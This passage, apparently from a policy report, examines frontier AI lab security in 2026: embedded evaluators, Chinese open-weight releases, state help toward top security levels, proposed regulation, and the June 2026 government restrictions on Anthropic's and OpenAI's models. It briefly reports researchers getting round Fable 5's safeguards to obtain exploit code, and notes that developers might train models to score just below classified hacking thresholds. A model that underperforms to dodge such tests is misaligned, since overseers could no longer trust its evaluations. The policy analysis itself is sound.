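Apollo Research has accepted these limits as a first step, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluator's right to explain them publicly an essential part of the agreement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two groups seemed allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't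 fulfil that promise.

OpenAI has some reason to guard its internal discussions, because in 2023 a hacker took details about the design of its technology from an employee forum. But thousands of employees can already read the company-wide Slack channels, so giving access to a few evaluators on company machines would add very little risk. The evaluators would also learn a good deal, since people are franker with colleagues than in an arranged interview. Keeping evaluators out seems to hinder scrutiny more than it improves security.

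The case for hiding the architecture is stronger. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a spy who compromised an evaluator with full access to both could get two companies' secrets at once. Anthropic reduces this danger by separating its resident evaluators even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

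Hiding the architecture also makes it harder for outsiders to check a lab's safety assessments. According to Mathur, before Anthropic uses an important algorithmic advance in training, it now assesses whether the advance would make its models harder to monitor. Outsiders who can't examine the advance have to take that assessment on trust.

A public report can be useful even when some of its evidence is redacted. To review an Anthropic risk report from February, METR read five passages that the company had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* where its conclusions relied on non-public information. An evaluator could check a lab's defences against theft in the same way and publish a rating without revealing how much data can leave a cluster. The work that Apollo,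 Transluce and Goodfire have described at OpenAI is about how models behave, so it won't show the public whether a spy could steal them.

### Why Chinese labs give weights away

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing attracts talented people. Chinese labs also have practical reasons for releasing their models. They are short of chips, and customers who run a model on their own machines don't use the lab's chips. Foreign companies that would never send data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on their own machines. A lab that trails the leaders may gain more from a popular free model than from a closed one that few people would buy.

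Publishing a model reveals only part of how to build it. Anyone can read the architecture from the files, but most Chinese labs keep their training data, much of their training code and their failed experiments private. Some also keep their best models closed. Alibaba, for example, published the weights of many Qwen3 models in 2025 but not those of the largest, Qwen3-Max.

These models may become less open as they become more valuable. Tunguz reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026 under a licence with almost no conditions, but two days later required a review for hosts with $10 billion in revenue that wanted to offer its flagship model. The condition helps Z.AI charge large cloud companies, which have to worry about lawsuits. It does nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service from obtaining the model, and Z.AI evidently accepts this.

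### The value of a small lead

Someone who steals a closed model gains only its advantage over the best free model, and only until free models catch up. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that frontier models lose their value within months, that the best ones are much alike, and that open and Chinese competitors give away similar models a few months later. If free models are seven months behind and a theft takes five months, the thief has a two-month advantage.

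Anthropic said in October that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 on 28 August, about six months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos and less than five months after the first partners did. Anyone who stole Mythos in April would have had a unique hacking tool for less than five months. Anthropic wants stricter rules for the industry, which gives it a reason to emphasise the Chinese model's abilities, but it was also admitting that its own lead was short.

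The same comparison weakens the case for some restrictions. When anyone can download a model that hacks almost as well as Mythos, refusing hacking requests from ordinary customers mostly inconveniences honest ones. Criminals can use the free model instead, where nobody can refuse their requests or close their accounts.

Even a short lead can be worth protecting. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and a thief with Mythos could have exploited flaws like these before anyone fixed them. Free models may be close behind partly because their makers distil the closed ones, so guarding the closed models better might lengthen the lead.

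The case for extreme security therefore depends on what a model can do that free models can't. Extreme security is hard to justify for a model that writes code slightly better than a free one, unless its weights would reveal methods useful for the next generation. It is much easier to justify for a model that can break encryption, which no free model is known to do. Anthropic roughly follows this approach by reserving its restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. A lab that adopted it fully would also relax its protection of each model as free ones caught up, and spend the money saved on protecting the next one.

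## When governments protect, restrict and supervise the labs

A model that can break encryption may justify extreme security, but a lab would probably need the government's help to reach SL5. In 2026, however, the US government did more to control who could use the labs' models than to protect the weights from theft.

### What only a state can supply

Intelligence agencies know how foreign spies break in, partly because they use similar methods themselves, but they keep most of that knowledge classified, so labs can't prepare for techniques they have never heard of. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on model weights, proposes faster security clearances for key lab staff so that officials can share this knowledge with them. Nevo also wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to attack the most important AI systems every three months,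 using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and deception. Some of these attacks would start with an employee's login, to test the defences against insiders.

An agency can also look much further into a job candidate's past than an employer can. Nevo thinks better screening may require exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules for American nuclear sites as a precedent. American agencies also know how to make tamper-resistant equipment, but have withheld some of that technology because it is sensitive. Nevo wants them to license it to chip makers.

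Only a state can search homes, seize devices and arrest people. Google found Ding's uploads in its own logs, but it needed the FBI to search his house.

Agencies fail to protect their own secrets too. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's hacking tools, and other attackers soon used one of them to spread ransomware around the world.

### A national sprint to SL5

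Nevo argues that companies won't pay for the highest security themselves, both because of competition, which Ladish also blamed, and because some of the worst outcomes cost a company little. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't change.

Nevo's plan would take two to three years, with the White House coordinating the military, the intelligence agencies and the science funders. These bodies would develop tools for finding and rewriting insecure code, harden AI chips against physical attack, and trace the suppliers of every important component. The government would also build small pilot data centres that run finished models but don't train them, followed by full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. It would own the full-scale sites and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy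 Department's national laboratories.

That is a lot of public money, but Anthropic alone now takes in billions of dollars a quarter, so the industry could afford to pay a share. Nevo doesn't propose how to divide the cost.

The sprint is meant to have the tools ready without making every lab use them, so Nevo says the sprint itself wouldn't slow AI progress. This is convincing for software and screening methods, but less so for buildings. Nevo suggests that the pilot sites could take in models that turn out to be critical after training, but moving the weights to a safer site doesn't undo an earlier theft.

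### Gladstone AI's investigation

Gladstone AI, whose interviews with lab insiders *The Washington Times* reported in 2024, makes a more alarming case for state protection in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The report draws on 12 months of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, former state hackers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. Harris and Harris also toured large data centres with former special forces operators to assess their security.

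They concluded that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has people or software inside them. They also found that American data centres depend on Chinese components that a spy could use for surveillance or sabotage, and that replacing those suppliers would take years. They thought the Chinese state might sometimes know more about a lab's latest advances than the American government does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

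Outsiders can't check the central claim. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and asterisks replace parts of the published text. In the firm's earlier investigation, lab insiders said that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, but no public case confirms this. Harris and Harris cite weaker public examples, including phishing emails to OpenAI staff and the theft of a Microsoft key, neither of which proves a break-in at a frontier lab. They also write that a former Google engineer, evidently Ding, passed AI secrets to Chinese firms, but the prosecutors at his trial offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone.

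One former OpenAI researcher said that the company's leaders probably know that China has infiltrated it and don't care. The researcher guessed that they expect only a light penalty for bad security but would lose their power if they fell behind. The researcher admitted this was speculation, but the penalty is something a government could change.

Harris and Harris want the government to prepare its own secure data centre and to disrupt similar projects in rival countries. Disrupting those projects would give China more reason to sabotage American data centres, the danger that critics of racing to superintelligence warn about.

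### Security rules in law

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating frontier developers. It would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

These companies would have to protect weights, training systems and internal processes against both outsiders and insiders. They would test their defences regularly, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they had found and how far they had got in fixing them. They would report a theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it. The agency would also set up channels for labs to report distillation to it and to each other, which might ease the worry that sharing such information breaks antitrust law.

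The framework sets no minimum security level. It calls only for protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise", a phrase that a lab and a regulator could interpret very differently. Weak security also isn't among its grounds for a fine or a ban, although an evaluator might count it towards a model's overall risk. An agency could therefore punish a lab more easily for hiding a theft than for the weak security that allowed it.

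In the two-lab example, each lab prefers speed as long as its expected loss from theft is below 25. If that loss is 15, an expected fine of more than 10 for weak security would make both labs secure their systems first. But if inspectors caught only one offender in four, the fine itself would have to be more than 40.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the system Anthropic wants to aircraft regulation, with mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. He also wants labs to work with the government against the most capable attackers. Congress has considered a narrower proposal, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July 2026 text published by Rep. Trahan's office counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody copies them. Anthropic's definition of such an incident requires exfiltration or malicious modification.

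Critics worry about how officials would use such power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government able to block a lab's revenue can extract concessions, which might begin as sensible safety measures and end as control over speech. Anthropic's proposed safeguards include requiring the agency to go to court before imposing a remedy and to treat equally capable models alike. Amodei shares some of this worry, and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely be fully entrusted with powerful AI.

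Strict rules can also favour large companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and secure buildings. Anthropic's proposed size thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but the rules would still benefit Anthropic, since they would also require its competitors to take on spending that it says it can't take on alone.

### The order and the letters of June 2026

The government acted by executive order and private letter while Anthropic asked for a public law. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the programme. By then the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft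 to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, agencies build a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

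Its opening mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of its instructions deals with securing the labs' own copies of their model weights. The closest is a condition that the government must protect any models it receives, including from its own insiders.

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic said that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

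On 26 June the department let a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new filter for the problem that had alarmed officials, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

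While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which described this as the first such request before an American model's launch. On 26 June OpenAI offered the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI objected in its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and shouldn't become the default. After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July.

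### The reasons officials gave

Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) is based on a copy of the letter. Officials also told Anthropic in person that they were acting because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The finding came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

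Neither reason fits the order well. The ban also covered citizens of Britain and Japan, both American allies, and a way around the safeguards would work just as well for an American criminal. Anthropic tested eight other models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and found that all could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

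Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision in Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he wouldn't confirm a newspaper's account that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that other departments hadn't reviewed it, because this kind of letter didn't require them to.

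Fear of theft explains little of this. A foreign spy with an account could have used Fable 5 without stealing anything. Preventing distillation is a possible justification, but the letter relied on the danger of military use.

The legal basis was doubtful too. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Experts told Reuters that export rules don't normally cover customers who use a model remotely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a stretch to say that the danger of distillation makes remote access an export. It notes that people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on foreign nationals in the United States don't treat sharing the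 finished program as an export.

The essay accepts, however, that giving a foreign employee access to the weights is probably an export. The government's legal case was therefore strongest where it affected the fewest people and had the most to do with theft. A permanent ban on such access would harm the labs by keeping many of their foreign researchers away from the models they build, and it would not address the risk from American insiders.

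### What remains secret

The public knows the text of Lutnick's letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. The government hasn't released the technical assessment behind it. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked for the factual basis and questioned whether the department had skipped a required public notice. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the 26 June letter that returned Mythos 5 mentioned that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but didn't explain what that meant.

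The voluntary testing framework is also private. Officials went through it with the largest companies in early August, and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they had no plans to publish it. Keeping the hacking tests classified is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train their models to score just below the threshold. It is less clear why the rules for choosing trusted partners need to be secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs complained about the secrecy. Labs that can't read the rules have to guess what to build, while their largest competitors have seen them.

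The administration says the system is voluntary. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary path. OpenAI agreed to a limited release two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so it had good reason to take the request seriously.

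Critics on the left and right have reached similar conclusions. The Center for American Progress warns in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold up a competitor of a company it favours. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to the courts. The more conservative Foundation for American Innovation argues in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order in effect set up involuntary preapproval.

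A White House accord of September 2026 covers controls and audits. Audits would help prevent theft only if the auditors tested how a lab guards its weights and methods, not just how its models behave.

### The state as customer

The US government also buys the models it restricts. OpenAI has a contract to supply AI for classified systems, and MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* (2026) notes that the full text of its agreement, and of Google's, isn't public. A network with no outside connection needs its own copy of the weights. That copy may be better guarded than any in the lab's data centres, but the lab can't monitor it and has to trust the government to protect it from insiders.

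Anthropic's relations with the government are much worse, at least in public. It refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration put it on a national security blacklist, which Anthropic has been fighting in court. Yet Goldstein (2026), in the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites a report that the company had placed about six engineers with the NSA to conduct offensive hacking operations. Goldstein doesn't identify the report and only presumes that the targets were China and Iran. If the report is right, one part of the government was relying on Anthropic's engineers while another treated the company as a security risk.

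The NSA's roles may conflict. It decides which models count as covered, it can use those models before most defenders do, and it spies on foreign networks. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report that officials wanted GPT-5.6 delayed so that intelligence agencies could identify threats before hostile governments got the model. An agency that finds a software flaw during such a delay can help fix it or keep it for its own spying. Trump's order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, but the order doesn't require the NSA to report every flaw it finds.

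A lab that works closely with one country's intelligence agency becomes a more valuable target for foreign services. Its engineers may learn which networks the agency is attacking and what tools it uses. A foreign service that had ranked the lab as an ordinary commercial target might then make it a top priority.

Foreign customers also have reason to worry. Axios reported that losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had set back allies' cyber capabilities. A European bank that relied on either model would have lost access to it on a Friday evening because of a letter the bank had never seen. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) considers the episode from India as a problem of AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without depending on another government's decisions.

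American officials distrust Chinese companies because Beijing can compel them in secret, and a foreign government can now make a similar argument about American labs. An important difference is that the American order could be challenged openly. Anthropic criticised it in public the same evening, a legal-technology company sued over it within two weeks, and members of Congress demanded its legal basis. Tanner found no comparable way to challenge a request under China's intelligence law. But these protections mainly help people in the United States, and a foreign ministry deciding whether to put its documents into Claude would have little influence over the outcome of such challenges.

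RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. Chinese open-weight models are especially attractive to a buyer that fears being cut off, because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model that runs on the buyer's own machines. But the buyer would still have to worry about hidden flaws planted during training.
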